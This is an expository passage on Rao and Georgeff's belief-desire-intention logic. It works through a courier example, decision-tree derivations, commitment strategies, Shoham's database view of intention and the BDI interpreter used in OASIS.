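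Rao and Georgeff accept that an agent with a choice of actions can't act intentionally until she has deliberated and chosen one. They suggest treating deliberation as an action in its own right, or letting the agent pick arbitrarily among the actions she intends. Neither suggestion quite fits a passenger stepping onto a ferry who has made up her mind but could still turn round. It would be enough to require that the intended action come next on the path she will in fact take, but the branching-time trees in their 1991 logic don't mark which path that is. In *Formal Methods in DAI* (distributed artificial intelligence), Singh, Rao and Georgeff later marked one path from each point as the real one, so that a formula can distinguish what will happen from what may.

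AI4 to AI6 give the agent access to her own attitudes. Strengthening them to equivalences would make believing that she intends something the same as intending it, and nested statements would reduce to simple ones. AI7 requires her to know that an event occurred, but not whether it succeeded. AI8 prevents her from putting off an intention forever, but she can satisfy the axiom by dropping the intention as well as by achieving it. Some intentions, such as keeping a van in good repair, have no natural end, and Rao and Georgeff suggest exempting them by restricting AI8 to intentions about actions.

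### A courier at a river

At eight in the morning, a courier is about to load a parcel that she has to deliver across a river. She has heard that the bridge may be closed. Once the van is loaded she could cross by the bridge if it is open, take the ferry, or stay where she is. She wants to deliver the parcel, and she has decided on the ferry. Her belief worlds are b₁, where the bridge is open, and b₂, where it is shut. Each has a goal sub-world and an intention sub-world:

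| | Bridge open | Bridge shut |
|---|---|---|
| Belief worlds | b₁: bridge, ferry, stay | b₂: ferry, stay |
| Goal worlds | g₁: bridge, ferry | g₂: ferry |
| Intention worlds | i₁: ferry | i₂: ferry |

Both crossings end in a delivery, and staying doesn't. To find out whether she has an attitude towards some statement, one checks whether the statement is true in both worlds of the relevant row:

| Statement | Believes it | Has it as a goal | Intends it |
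|---|---|---|---|
| optional ◇delivered | yes | yes | yes |
| inevitable ◇delivered | no | yes | yes |
| optional ◇done(ferry) | yes | yes | yes |
| inevitable ◇done(ferry) | no | no | yes |
| optional ◇done(bridge) | no | no | no |

The courier believes that she can deliver the parcel but not that she inevitably will, because both belief worlds have a branch on which she stays. Her goal worlds omit that branch, so delivery is inevitable in them. Her goals don't settle how she crosses, because g₁ still contains the bridge, but her intentions do. One branch in a single tree represents the difference between wanting to be across and having decided on the ferry.

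She remains uncertain about the bridge throughout. The bridge is open in b₁, g₁ and i₁ and shut in b₂, g₂ and i₂, so she neither believes nor intends that it is open. She doesn't believe that crossing it is optional, because b₂ has no branch where she crosses, or that crossing it is impossible, because b₁ has one. Loading comes first in the example because, under AI3, she could not intend to take the ferry as her very next action while the other branches remained.

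Suppose instead that she thinks the bridge is almost certainly open and sets out to cross it. By the result derived from AI1 and AI2, she can intend to cross only if every one of her belief worlds has a branch on which she does. World b₂ has no such branch, so she can't intend to cross as long as b₂ is among her belief worlds, however unlikely it is. This is stricter than Bratman's asymmetry thesis, which rules out intending what one believes one won't do. People seem to intend things they aren't sure are possible, such as opening a jar with a tight lid.

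Distinguishing success from failure partly solves the problem. We can add a branch to b₂ on which she attempts the crossing but fails because a barrier blocks the road. She can then intend to *do* the crossing, since done(bridge) is true whether she succeeds or fails, but she still can't intend to *succeed* in it. Bratman said something similar about the traveller with two possible flights, who intends to try for each but doesn't intend to take either.

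### From decision trees to possible worlds

The courier's goals and intentions were simply given, but one can also derive them from probabilities and payoffs using a decision tree. The tree has decision nodes, where the agent chooses, chance nodes, where her environment determines what happens, and terminal nodes, which carry payoffs. *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (Rao and Georgeff 2013, first presented in 1991) turns such a tree into a set of time trees. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff 1995) uses the same method to derive all three accessibility relations, with "desire" replacing the earlier term "goal".

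Suppose the courier thinks the bridge is open with probability 0.6. An open bridge would get her a payoff of 10, the ferry 7 because it is slower, and both staying and finding the bridge shut 0. Her decision tree begins with a choice between the three options, and the branch for the bridge leads to a chance node with two outcomes. The derivation then takes four steps:

1. For each outcome of the chance node, make a copy of the decision tree in which the chance node is gone and the bridge branch leads straight to that outcome. This gives one tree in which trying the bridge gets her across and another in which it fails.
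2. Assign the first tree a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4. These two trees are her belief worlds.
3. Attach the payoffs to the paths. The same trees, with payoffs, are her desire worlds, and one may delete the paths that have a payoff of zero. Staying then disappears from both trees and the failed crossing disappears from the second, which leaves exactly g₁ and g₂.
4. Apply a rule of deliberation and keep only the best course of action. The expected payoff of trying the bridge is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is less than the ferry's 7. Only the ferry remains in each tree, as in i₁ and i₂.

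If the probability of an open bridge were 0.8, the expected payoff of trying it would be 8, and the courier would intend to try the bridge instead. Her intention world for the shut bridge would then have to include the branch on which she tries and fails, but step 3 has deleted that branch from the desire world. Rao and Georgeff say this deletion loses no generality, which is true only if the best course never risks a payoff of zero. Without the deletion, the construction works, and the courier intends an attempt that she believes may fail.

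An agent's intentions also depend on her rule of deliberation. Under maximin, she chooses the option with the best worst outcome. The worst outcome of trying the bridge is 0 and that of the ferry is 7, so the courier takes the ferry however likely the bridge is to be open. Rao and Georgeff illustrate the effect of the rule with a politician, Phil, who can stand again for his safe seat in the House of Representatives or try for the Senate. He values winning the Senate seat at 300, keeping the House seat at 200 and losing the Senate race at 100, and he can order an opinion poll first. Under maximin, he intends to stand for the House in every future and leaves open whether to hold a poll. If he maximises expected value, he intends to hold the poll and to stand for the Senate if voters approve, and for the House if they don't.

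So Phil has an unconditional intention under maximin and a conditional one under expected value. Rao and Georgeff mark the difference with a subscript on INTEND that names the rule. They also prove that if a rule selects a plan as best, the agent has an intention, relative to that rule, in which carrying out the plan is an option. The plan is optional rather than required because several plans may tie for best.

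Phil can also retire from politics. He believes he has this option, so it appears in his belief worlds, but he doesn't seriously consider it, so it is absent from his goal worlds, like the courier's option of staying put. Existing intentions limit the choice further. If Phil already intended to stand for the Senate, his decision tree would contain no branch for the House. An intention to be rich and famous could have led him to draw up the tree. This is how Rao and Georgeff represent Bratman's claim that plans determine both the problem an agent is solving and the options open to her.

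The derivation gives intention worlds a clear interpretation as a record of the agent's latest deliberation, but it also changes the logic. All the worlds now come from one decision tree, so every goal world is a sub-world of some belief world, and Rao and Georgeff include this in their conditions. Whatever the agent believes is inevitable is then true in all her goal and intention worlds, so she intends it, just as Cohen and Levesque's traveller has a crowded cabin as a goal. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that these conditions are very strong and refer to weaker ones elsewhere.

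Rao and Georgeff return from the decision tree to a logic without numbers by reducing probabilities and payoffs to two values, so that an agent either believes something or doesn't, and either desires it or doesn't. This suits designers who have no good estimates of the numbers. It also means that a courier who thinks there is a 0.4 probability that the bridge is shut has the same belief worlds as one who puts the probability at 0.001.

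Their own application was OASIS, an air-traffic system then being tested at Sydney airport, in which a software agent represented each arriving aircraft. If wind were the only uncertainty, an aircraft agent would have one belief world for each possible wind velocity at a point on its route. The branches of each world represent the speeds and altitudes at which the aircraft can fly. The desire worlds contain only the paths that reach the airport at the assigned time, and the intention worlds contain only the best of those for fuel consumption and aircraft performance. The wind corresponds to the state of the bridge in the courier example, and the choice of speed and altitude corresponds to the courier's choice between bridge and ferry.

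### Realism, strong realism and weak realism

By 1995, Rao and Georgeff no longer thought there had to be one correct set of axioms. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff compare two sets of accessible worlds in two ways. One set may contain the other, overlap with it or have nothing in common with it, and the individual trees may be identical, incomparable or sub-worlds of one another. From the combinations they obtain twelve BDI systems, some of whose axioms follow from others. Three of the ways of linking belief and desire have names:

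| | Condition on the agent | May the courier want to cross a bridge that may be shut? | Must she want whatever she believes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | If she believes something, she desires it | yes | yes |
| Strong realism | If she desires something, she believes it is an option | no | no |
| Weak realism | If she desires something, she doesn't believe its negation is inevitable | yes | no |

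Cohen and Levesque require realism, and the 1991 logic requires strong realism. Weak realism requires only that the sets of worlds overlap, as in Sadek's proposal. The answers in the table are for the case where b₂ has no branch for a failed crossing. Weak realism then allows the courier to want to cross the bridge, because b₁ has a branch on which she crosses it.

Weak realism looks like the best of the three. Rao and Georgeff say that a system meets both of the requirements they consider if every two of its sets of belief, desire and intention worlds overlap. The agent's attitudes are then consistent with one another, but she need not want what she believes or believe that she will do what she intends. Her desires and intentions are also not closed under the implications of her beliefs. Systems built on sub-worlds satisfy only some of these requirements, which fits what Rao and Georgeff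 had conceded about their first logic and the asymmetry thesis.

But strong realism has an advantage for a designer. Every belief world has an intention sub-world, so the agent has a course of action to follow whichever of her belief worlds turns out to be actual. Under weak realism, the courier could intend to cross the bridge and have no plan for what to do if it is shut. This is often acceptable for a person, who can think again at the barrier, but it may be worth excluding in a program that lands aircraft. The choice depends on whether one wants to describe how people intend or specify how a machine should, and Rao and Georgeff let the designer choose the system that suits the application.

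### Axiomatisation and decision procedures

In 1991, Rao and Georgeff did not try to show that their axioms were complete, meaning that every formula true in all the relevant models can be proved from them. Rao (1995), in *Decision Procedures for Propositional Linear-Time Belief-Desire-Intention Logics*, treated the simpler case of linear time. Rao and Georgeff (1998), in *Decision procedures for BDI logics*, gave sound and complete axiomatisations for a family of branching-time BDI logics. Soundness means that every provable formula is true in all the relevant models. They complained that most earlier formalisations of agents lacked such results, which left it unclear how those formalisations could help anyone build an agent.

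Rao and Georgeff also provided decision procedures based on tableaux. A tableau procedure tests whether a formula is valid by trying to construct a model in which it is false. To test INTEND(inevitable ◇p) → BEL(optional ◇p) under strong realism, one assumes that an agent intends p to come about inevitably but has a belief world with no path to p. This belief world has a goal sub-world, which has an intention sub-world. Every path in the intention world reaches p, and those paths also exist in the belief world, which contradicts the assumption. The attempt fails, so the formula is valid. If the procedure did construct a model, the designer could use it to see a situation in which the formula is false.

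According to Rao and Georgeff, the computational complexity of these procedures is no greater than that of the underlying temporal logic, so adding the three attitudes makes the problem little harder. But even for CTL, one of the simpler branching-time logics, deciding whether a formula has a model can take time exponential in its length. No such procedure could cover the entire 1991 language, because it includes first-order logic, and no algorithm can decide which first-order formulas are valid.

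Rao and Georgeff admit that an agent program modelled directly on their theory would need proof procedures that are not computable. A program that must respond to a changing wind cannot wait for a proof of unpredictable length. Rao and Georgeff recommend using a theorem prover offline to reason about the agent's behaviour, and running a simpler program in the agent itself. *Formal Methods in DAI* similarly distinguishes the language in which an agent reasons, which has to be fast, from the language in which a designer reasons about the agent, which has to be expressive. Rao and Georgeff's logic is much better suited to the designer.

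### Logical omniscience and intended implications

Because of logical omniscience, the courier intends every theorem of logic, including those nobody has proved. She also intends every logical consequence of what she intends. Since she intends the parcel to be delivered, she intends it to be delivered or burnt.

This sounds less odd if we read INTEND(φ) as "φ is true in all the futures she has selected". The parcel is delivered in all these futures, so in all of them it is delivered or burnt. The reading also explains why burning the parcel would not be enough, since she also has the stronger intention to deliver it. A designer can use the logic in this way to work out what is true if the agent does what she has settled on. But on this reading, intending a theorem is not a commitment, because nothing the agent does could bring the theorem about or prevent it, and it makes no difference to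 her planning.

Axiom K, which closes intentions under intended implications, also has a drawback. If the courier intends to take the ferry, and has a standing intention to text her office if she takes it, then under the axiom she already intends to text her office, even if she has never thought of the two together. Good reasoning should lead her to roughly that intention, but Bratman's agent has to form it by filling in her plan, and may fail to. The logic can't describe somebody who holds both intentions but hasn't combined them, or represent the reasoning by which she might do so.

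One alternative is to list an agent's beliefs and intentions explicitly, as sentences, so that she has only those on the list. *Formal Methods in DAI* says this approach solves the problem of omniscience but has received little attention because it doesn't naturally support inferences from one attitude to another. For example, the inference from intending an outcome to believing it possible would no longer follow from the relations between possible worlds, so a designer would have to add it as a separate rule. Hybrid approaches keep possible worlds but restrict them with some form of explicit representation.

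Logical omniscience also causes a contradiction among the axioms. AI8 requires an agent to give up every intention eventually, but she intends every logical truth at every moment, so she can never give up those intentions. Since AI8 is stated for any formula φ, it is false in every model. The restriction that Rao and Georgeff suggest to allow for intentions like keeping a van in repair also solves this problem, provided that "she will take the ferry or she won't" doesn't count as an intention about an action. The courier must then give up her intention to take the ferry at some point, but none of the eight axioms determines whether she does so because she has reached the far bank, heard that the ferry has broken down, or found a cheaper way across.

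## Rao and Georgeff's rules for keeping and dropping an intention

Rao and Georgeff add a ninth axiom to specify when the courier may give up her intention. It has three versions, each for a different type of agent.

Cohen and Levesque built persistence into the definition of intention, so an agent who gives up too early never had the intention. Rao and Georgeff move commitment out of the definition and into the rules for revising intentions. The courier's intention worlds at eight o'clock determine whether she intends then to deliver the parcel, and her commitment strategy determines how long she keeps that intention. If she drops it at nine because a friend invites her to lunch, she still had the intention at eight, but she wasn't single-minded about it.

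The change also brings the logic closer to treating commitment as a disposition. Cohen and Levesque's definition depends only on what actually happens, whereas Rao and Georgeff's axioms apply to every branch of the time tree. If the friend rings on some branch and the courier then gives up a delivery she could still make, she isn't single-minded, even if the friend never actually rings.

### The three commitment strategies

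In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff divide a commitment into a commitment condition, which the agent maintains, and a termination condition, which releases her from maintaining it. They restrict the commitment condition to intentions, because an agent has no direct control over her beliefs and desires. The courier can decide to keep driving towards the landing but can't decide to go on believing that the ferry is running. Different termination conditions produce different types of agent, and Rao and Georgeff leave the choice between them to the designer. *The Semantics of Intention Maintenance for Rational Agents* (Georgeff and Rao, 1995) returns to how agents maintain their intentions.

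Some recent designs still separate the conditions for keeping and dropping an intention. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes a theory of AI agents that act on their own initiative. In this theory, each intention has a persistence condition and a termination condition, and it can be dormant while the agent remains committed to it.

All three of Rao and Georgeff's axioms use the operator U, "until", in a weak sense. The formula ψ U χ is true on a path if χ holds at some point and ψ holds at every point before it, or if ψ simply holds forever. With φ for whatever the agent intends to bring about, the axioms are:

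| Strategy | Axiom | She keeps the intention until |
|---|---|---|
| Blind (AI9a) | INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable(INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U BEL(φ)) | she believes φ |
| Single-minded (AI9b) | INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable(INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ))) | she believes φ, or no longer believes that φ is an option |
| Open-minded (AI9c) | INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable(INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ))) | she believes φ, or no longer has the option of φ as a goal |

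The rows differ only in their termination condition. An agent can be committed to means or to ends, since φ can describe an action, such as taking the ferry, or a state, such as the parcel being delivered. The axioms cover only intentions that φ come about on every path, so they do not constrain an agent who merely intends φ to be possible.

A single-minded agent can drop an intention more easily than the name suggests. Sardina and Padgham (2007), in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, describe single-minded commitment as keeping a goal until it succeeds or the agent believes it impossible. Under AI9b, the agent is released earlier, once she stops believing that φ is possible, and a single belief world with no path to φ is enough for that. Suppose the courier hears that the ferry may have broken down, and for all she knows the bridge is shut too. She doesn't believe that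 delivery is impossible, but she no longer believes that it is an option, so AI9b releases her. She must then drop the intention, because under AI1 and AI2 she can intend the delivery only if she believes she has the option. In the same state of doubt, Cohen and Levesque's traveller would have to keep her goal. Rao and Georgeff equate Cohen and Levesque's fanatical agent with a single-minded agent whose beliefs are true, and their relativised agent with an open-minded one whose beliefs are true, but this difference makes the match only rough.

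Later work on machine learning still uses the stricter rule. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, treats an agent as committed to a goal if a measure of how well its behaviour serves that goal stays high until the agent believes the goal has been achieved or is no longer feasible.

### Three events on the courier's route

At eight the courier intends that the parcel will inevitably be delivered. At nine, one of three things could happen. A flood could close both the bridge and the ferry, leaving no way across. The customer could ring to cancel, so that the courier could still deliver the parcel but would no longer want to. Or the courier could hand the parcel over at what she takes to be the right address and believe she has delivered it.

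| Event | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery turns out to be impossible | keeps the intention | drops it | drops it |
| The customer cancels | keeps it | keeps it | drops it |
| She believes she has delivered the parcel | may drop it | may drop it | may drop it |

The open-minded courier still drops her intention after the flood, even though AI9c doesn't mention beliefs about what is possible. Under AI1, if an option is among her goals, she believes she has that option. When she stops believing that she can deliver the parcel, delivering it stops being one of her goals, so she drops the intention.

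If the blind courier keeps her intention despite the flood, AI1 and AI2 require her to go on believing that she can get across. Rao and Georgeff accept this in *BDI Agents*, where they describe a blindly committed agent as one that denies any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its commitments. The single-minded courier has a milder version of this problem when the customer cancels. As long as she believes she can deliver the parcel, AI9b makes her keep the intention, and AI2 then keeps delivery among her goals even if no one wants the parcel. These requirements are hard to reconcile with the reason for restricting commitment to intentions, which was that agents can't directly control their beliefs and desires.

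In the last row, the courier *may* drop the intention because "until" requires nothing more of her once she believes the parcel is delivered. This holds even if she actually gave it to the wrong household. AI8 then requires her to drop the intention eventually.

Rao and Georgeff also suggest mixed strategies, and they find it particularly interesting to combine open-mindedness about ends with single-mindedness about means. An agent of this kind can change her ends, but she doesn't reconsider a means once she has committed to it. Suppose the courier is such an agent and the customer cancels. She drops the delivery, but the ferry is still running, so under AI9b she keeps her intention to take it. On a literal reading of the axioms, she crosses the river with nothing to deliver. The axioms don't link an intention to the further intention it serves, although on Meyer and colleagues' summary of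 Bratman, abandoning the further intention is a reason to abandon the one that serves it.

Without this link, an agent can also keep pursuing a poor means when a better one is available. Sardina and Padgham imagine an agent who wants to quench her thirst and adopts the subgoal of buying a can of soda. The shop has sold out of soda but has bottles of water. She should buy water rather than give up on drinking or wait at the shop for the next delivery. But a single-minded agent who believes that more soda will arrive has to keep intending to buy it. Sardina and Padgham designed an agent programming language in which she switches to water, because the program records which goals serve which.

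### From persistence to success

Rao and Georgeff prove several theorems about agents who satisfy AI1 to AI8 and one of the three strategies. According to Theorem 1(a), a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe that she has achieved what she intends:

INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable ◇BEL(φ)

The proof is short:

1. Assume that the agent intends φ to come about inevitably.
2. By AI9a, on every path she either comes to believe φ at some point, having kept the intention until then, or keeps the intention forever.
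3. By AI8, every path contains a point at which she no longer has the intention. So there is no path on which she keeps it forever.
4. On every path, therefore, she comes to believe φ.

Step 2 uses the weak sense of "until", which allows the intention to last forever, and step 3 uses the ban on infinite deferral to rule that out. AI8 can't be true of every formula, so the proof needs the restricted version, which covers only intentions about actions. We can take φ to be "the courier has just delivered the parcel".

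Single-minded and open-minded agents have a second way to drop an intention, so the corresponding results need an extra premise to rule it out. In Theorem 1(b), the single-minded agent must keep believing that φ is an option until she believes φ. In Theorem 1(c), the open-minded agent must keep that option as a goal until she believes φ. The rest of the proof is the same.

Rao and Georgeff call an agent competent if her beliefs are true, BEL(φ) → φ (AI10). Under Theorem 2, a competent agent who inevitably comes to believe that she has delivered the parcel inevitably does deliver it. Rao and Georgeff point out that few real agents could fully satisfy AI10, because it also requires true beliefs about the future, and they suggest restricting it to beliefs about the present or about primitive actions. This restricted version is enough for the courier, since the theorem only requires her to be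 right when she believes she has made the delivery.

These theorems prove less than they seem to, because the proof doesn't depend on what the courier does. Even if she sat in the depot all day, the axioms would still imply that she comes to believe she has delivered the parcel, because they allow her intention to end in no other way. If she is competent, the parcel is delivered on every branch, including those on which she stays at the depot. The axioms exclude any world where she intends a delivery and never makes it, but they don't explain how she succeeds. Singh objected that, on Cohen and Levesque's account, an agent's persistent goal could guarantee the sale of her neighbour's house, and the same objection applies here.

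Rao and Georgeff concede that their proofs don't use AI3, the axiom that leads from intention to action, so the results hold whether or not the agent acts intentionally. They add that the extra premises in Theorem 1(b) and 1(c) must be true of the real world, and that the agent cannot make them true. The courier, for example, can't guarantee that she will keep believing the river can be crossed.

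### Acting only on intentions

To repair this, Rao and Georgeff consider an agent who performs only intentional actions. At every point she intends one primitive action and, by AI3, does it. They argue that in a world without surprises she should also preserve her beliefs. If she believes that φ can still come about after an action, she still believes it once she has acted.

By Theorem 3(a), a single-minded agent who intends φ, acts only on her intentions and preserves her beliefs about φ will inevitably come to believe φ. The proof starts from AI1 and AI2, which imply that if the courier intends to deliver the parcel, she believes delivery is an option. (Rao and Georgeff cite AI2 and AI3 at this step, which looks like a slip.) She still believes delivery is an option after loading the van, after driving to the landing and after boarding the ferry. So she keeps that belief until she believes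 the parcel has been delivered, which is the premise Theorem 1(b) requires. If she is also competent, it follows that the parcel is delivered (Theorem 3(b)).

This is an improvement in one respect, since the courier can make sure that she acts only on her intentions, but her beliefs still survive only if there is no flood. The formal condition is also too weak. It requires the belief to survive on at least one path after each action, but an action can succeed or fail. If the van starts, the courier may go on believing that she can deliver the parcel, and if it doesn't start, she may stop believing it and drop her intention. The first path is enough to satisfy the condition, even though she never comes to believe φ on the second. Rao and Georgeff's description in words suggests that they meant the belief to survive whatever the outcome.

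Even then, a more basic problem remains, because the theorem requires the courier's actions to be intentional but not to have anything to do with the parcel. She could intend to sort invoices at every moment of the day, and sort them, while still believing that she can make the delivery. AI8 requires her to drop the intention to deliver at some point, and AI9b allows this only if she believes that she has delivered the parcel. Creel and colleagues addressed the same difficulty in Cohen and Levesque's logic by assuming that a committed agent eventually forms a plan that she believes is about to succeed, but Theorem 3 has no such assumption.

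Rao and Georgeff also conclude from the theorem that an agent has no reason to drop an intention merely because she expects to fulfil it. She believes every theorem of the logic, including this one, so she can reason that she will succeed if she acts on her intentions and may fail if she doesn't. This is their answer to what Drew McDermott called the Little Nell problem. In Meyer and colleagues' description, a girl is in mortal danger and a rescuer intends to save her. He is confident that his actions will succeed, concludes that she will be safe, and drops his intention because she no longer needs rescuing. If the rescuer considers only one future, and the girl is safe in it, it is hard to say where he went wrong. In a time tree, he believes only that there is a path on which she is safe, and other paths remain on which she is not.

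Branching time is only part of the solution, however. Under all three axioms, believing that the girl *is* safe releases the rescuer, but believing only that she *will be* safe does not. A linear-time logic with the same release condition would also hold him to his intention.

### The OASIS sequencer

OASIS, the air-traffic system under test at Sydney airport, ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once. Besides the agents for individual aircraft, it had a sequencer, which worked out the best order of arrival and gave each aircraft a landing time. Rao and Georgeff describe its commitment to this sequence as single-minded. The sequencer keeps to it until one of two things happens:

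- it believes that all the aircraft have landed in the given sequence, or
- it does not believe there is a possibility that the next aircraft will meet its assigned time.

Suppose the sequencer has scheduled flight QF001 to land at 19:00 and QF003 at 19:01, and the wind changes. If QF001 can still land at 19:00 by flying faster, the sequencer keeps the schedule. If it can't, the sequencer may drop its commitment to that schedule and work out a new one. Under classical decision theory, it would recalculate the entire sequence every time the wind changed, even if every aircraft could still land on time.

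Rao and Georgeff object that recalculating takes time, during which the wind may change again. A conventional program, by contrast, runs to the end without checking whether its results are still useful. Single-minded commitment avoids both problems if the agent can recognise a significant change almost instantly. Commitment saves little time if checking whether QF001 can still land at 19:00 takes as long as calculating a new sequence.

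The drawback is that after a change of wind, a different order might burn less fuel, but the sequencer would not look for it if all the aircraft could still keep their times. Rao and Georgeff don't report how often this happened or how much fuel it wasted, so OASIS shows that designers can use single-minded commitment in practice, but not that it outperforms the alternatives.

The sequencer's second release condition also departs from AI9b. It concerns only the next aircraft, whereas the sequencer intends all of them to land in order and on time. If the tenth aircraft can no longer land on time, the intended outcome is impossible, and AI9b would release the sequencer at once. The OASIS rule keeps it to the schedule until the tenth aircraft is next in line. This rule is easier to check and leads to fewer recalculations, but the sequencer may keep following a schedule even when it could determine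 that the schedule will fail.

### What the rules leave out

The axioms don't specify when an agent should fulfil an intention. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) makes this criticism of approaches that, like Rao and Georgeff's, treat intention as commitment to a goal. A courier who intends that the parcel will eventually be delivered can put it off until next month without violating AI9b. To give her a deadline, the designer has to write it into φ, for example by making her intention that the parcel be delivered by noon.

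The axioms also don't explain how intentions are formed. They apply to an intention the agent already has, and they don't determine what she should intend once she is released from it. After the flood, the single-minded courier is free to take the parcel back to the depot, post it or leave it in the van. Rao and Georgeff treat this choice separately, using the decision trees to derive intention worlds from probabilities and payoffs.

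The larger omission is that the rules don't specify when an agent should reconsider an intention. Suppose the courier has committed herself to the ferry and then learns that the bridge is open and would save her an hour. If she is single-minded about the ferry, she has to take it. If she is open-minded, she can switch once taking the ferry is no longer one of her goals, but AI9c doesn't specify when her goals should change. She would satisfy the axiom whether she changed them with every passing thought or never changed them. Bratman's traveller, by contrast, relies on habits to judge whether a cheaper flight is worth the trouble of thinking again. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that they have dealt only with the maintenance of intentions and leave reconsideration to later work, so a designer who adopts their rules still has to decide which news should make an agent reconsider.

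## Intention as a stored plan

Some theorists, and the designers of BDI programs, think of intentions as entries that an agent keeps and works from, like the items on a courier's delivery list. Such a list can include "deliver the parcel" without including "deliver or burn the parcel". In Rao and Georgeff's logic, however, a courier who intends to deliver the parcel also intends to deliver it or burn it.

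Konolige and Pollack (1993), in *A Representationalist Theory of Intention*, object that other formal theories of intention all used normal modal logics, in which axiom K holds and the agent intends every logical truth. Their theory is representationalist, meaning that it describes intentions as items the agent holds in mind. They claim that it is much simpler and captures properties of intention that earlier theories did not.

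A list of intentions can represent the courier when she intends to take the ferry and intends to text her office if she does, but has not yet combined the two. It can also record that she is taking the ferry in order to deliver the parcel. But it needs a separate rule to keep the entries compatible with her beliefs.

### Dated entries in a database

In *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective* (2009), Yoav Shoham treats intention as a problem of database management. A planner decides what to do and passes its decisions to two databases, one for beliefs and one for intentions. Each intention is an action paired with a time. Whenever the planner adds something, the two databases must remain consistent together.

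Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham formalised this idea in a logic in 2010. Van Zee, Dastani and colleagues later showed that its axioms were incomplete and that its test for whether beliefs and intentions are compatible was too weak, and they fixed both problems. Icard and Pacuit then wrote *Intention as Commitment toward Time* with some of these critics, adding a theory of revision.

The paper begins with a household robot, Bobby, whose manufacturer builds three versions that each handle commitments badly. The first abandons each errand as soon as somebody gives it another. The second puts off shopping until the last moment, is held up by an open bridge and finds the shop closed. The third can schedule tasks but not reschedule them, so when cleaning takes from noon until three, it misses the shopping planned for two o'clock and there is no dinner.

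Two rules connect the databases. First, an agent who intends an action believes that its results will follow, and can plan on that basis. Second, she need not believe that the action's preconditions will hold, but she must not believe that they won't. A courier can therefore intend to cross by the bridge at nine while unsure whether it is open, and plan what she'll do on the far side. Strong realism forbids this intention if even one of her belief worlds has no way across the bridge. The second rule is also weaker than Bratman's demand for means-end coherence, because the agent can leave open how the preconditions will come about.

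Beliefs that rest on intentions, such as the courier's belief that she'll be across by ten, are called weak. Strong beliefs concern what is possible or inevitable whatever she decides. Her intentions are coherent if her strong beliefs don't rule out a course of events in which the preconditions for the entire sequence hold. For an intention to do a at time 1 and b at time 3, the condition is:

◇₀ ⋁ₓ pre(a, x, b)₁

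Here ◇₀ means "it is possible at time 0", and x ranges over every action she could perform at time 2. The precondition applies to the sequence because an agent may be able to perform either action but not both. Bobby, for example, has enough money for food or for cleaning equipment, so each purchase would pass the test alone but the two together fail it.

### How a new belief forces an intention out

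Suppose that at eight o'clock the courier's plan has two entries: cross by the bridge at nine, and hand over the parcel at ten. The bridge and the ferry are the only ways to get across in time. She then learns that the bridge is shut.

She revises her strong beliefs first, without considering her intentions. This order rules out wishful thinking, so she can't reject the news to protect her plan, as a blindly committed agent would. The revision follows the AGM postulates, a standard set of conditions on rational belief change. Since she had been unsure about the bridge, the news doesn't contradict her beliefs and she adds it to them.

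Next she revises her intentions. The result must be coherent, it may contain only old entries and any new one the planner has supplied, and it must not drop an entry that could have stayed. There is no new entry here, which leaves four possibilities:

| Entries she could keep | Coherent? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge and the handover | no, she can't cross by the bridge | excluded |
| The bridge only | no, for the same reason | excluded |
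| The handover only | yes, she could take the ferry at nine | required |
| Neither | yes | excluded, because the handover could have stayed |

The courier therefore drops the bridge crossing but keeps the handover, which leaves nothing planned for nine o'clock. The database can't add the ferry by itself, so the planner has to fill the gap. If the courier learns that the ferry has also broken down, the handover becomes incoherent too, and she has to drop it.

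Because of the remaining entry, if the ferry is on every path that leads to a handover at ten, the courier now weakly believes that she will take it, although she has no intention to. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* gives a more alarming example. Bobby intends to buy food and later cleaning equipment, and can't afford both, but could rob a bank in between. The two purchases may then be coherent, and the database may even imply that Bobby will rob the bank. Intentions pass the coherence test if the intended actions are possible together, even if nobody would accept what makes them possible.

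If a new intention fits with all the old ones, the agent keeps them all, so Bobby no longer has to forget the beer merely because somebody asks it to clean. If they conflict, the new intention takes precedence whenever it is coherent by itself, even if the agent has to drop every old one. The theory assumes that the planner has already decided to accept the new intention. The conditions also don't determine which of two old intentions to drop when dropping either would resolve the conflict. The designer must supply a selection function, representing the agent's preferences, to make that choice. So whether Bobby keeps its promises still depends largely on parts of the program outside the database.

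### The BDI interpreter

Rao and Georgeff's own software also stores intentions, and its ancestor is older than their logic. Georgeff and Amy Lansky's Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) dates from 1987, according to Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2007), who count it among the most influential approaches to programming agents. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff present an abstract interpreter with separate structures for beliefs, desires and intentions, and a queue of events. After setting up its initial state, the program repeats seven steps:

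| Line of the loop | What the program does | In a courier's program |
|---|---|---|
| option-generator | reads the event queue and lists the options | a parcel has arrived; it could go by bridge or ferry |
| deliberate | selects the options to adopt | it selects the ferry |
| update-intentions | adds them to the stored intentions | it stores the ferry plan |
| execute | performs an action if it intends one now | it loads the van |
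| get-new-external-events | adds outside events to the queue | the customer has changed the address |
| drop-successful-attitudes | removes achieved desires and fulfilled intentions | it removes the intention to load |
| drop-impossible-attitudes | removes impossible desires and intentions | it would remove the ferry plan if the service stopped |

The last two lines resemble single-minded commitment. They remove what the program has achieved or can't achieve, but don't check whether another option is better than the ferry. A better option can enter only through the first line. Rao and Georgeff therefore suggest adding a procedure at the end of the loop that determines which changes to the intentions the option generator will notice. The designer can use it to decide what should prompt reconsideration, which neither the axioms nor the procedure specifies.

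The loop follows the theory too closely to be practical, and Rao and Georgeff don't specify how it could generate options and deliberate quickly. PRS and its successor dMARS use the same loop with simpler representations. They store explicit beliefs only about the present, and only as simple facts or their negations. They can store "the bridge is open" or "the bridge is not open", but not "either the bridge is open or the ferry is running". In these systems, most of what the courier knew about her possible futures has to be stored in her plans.

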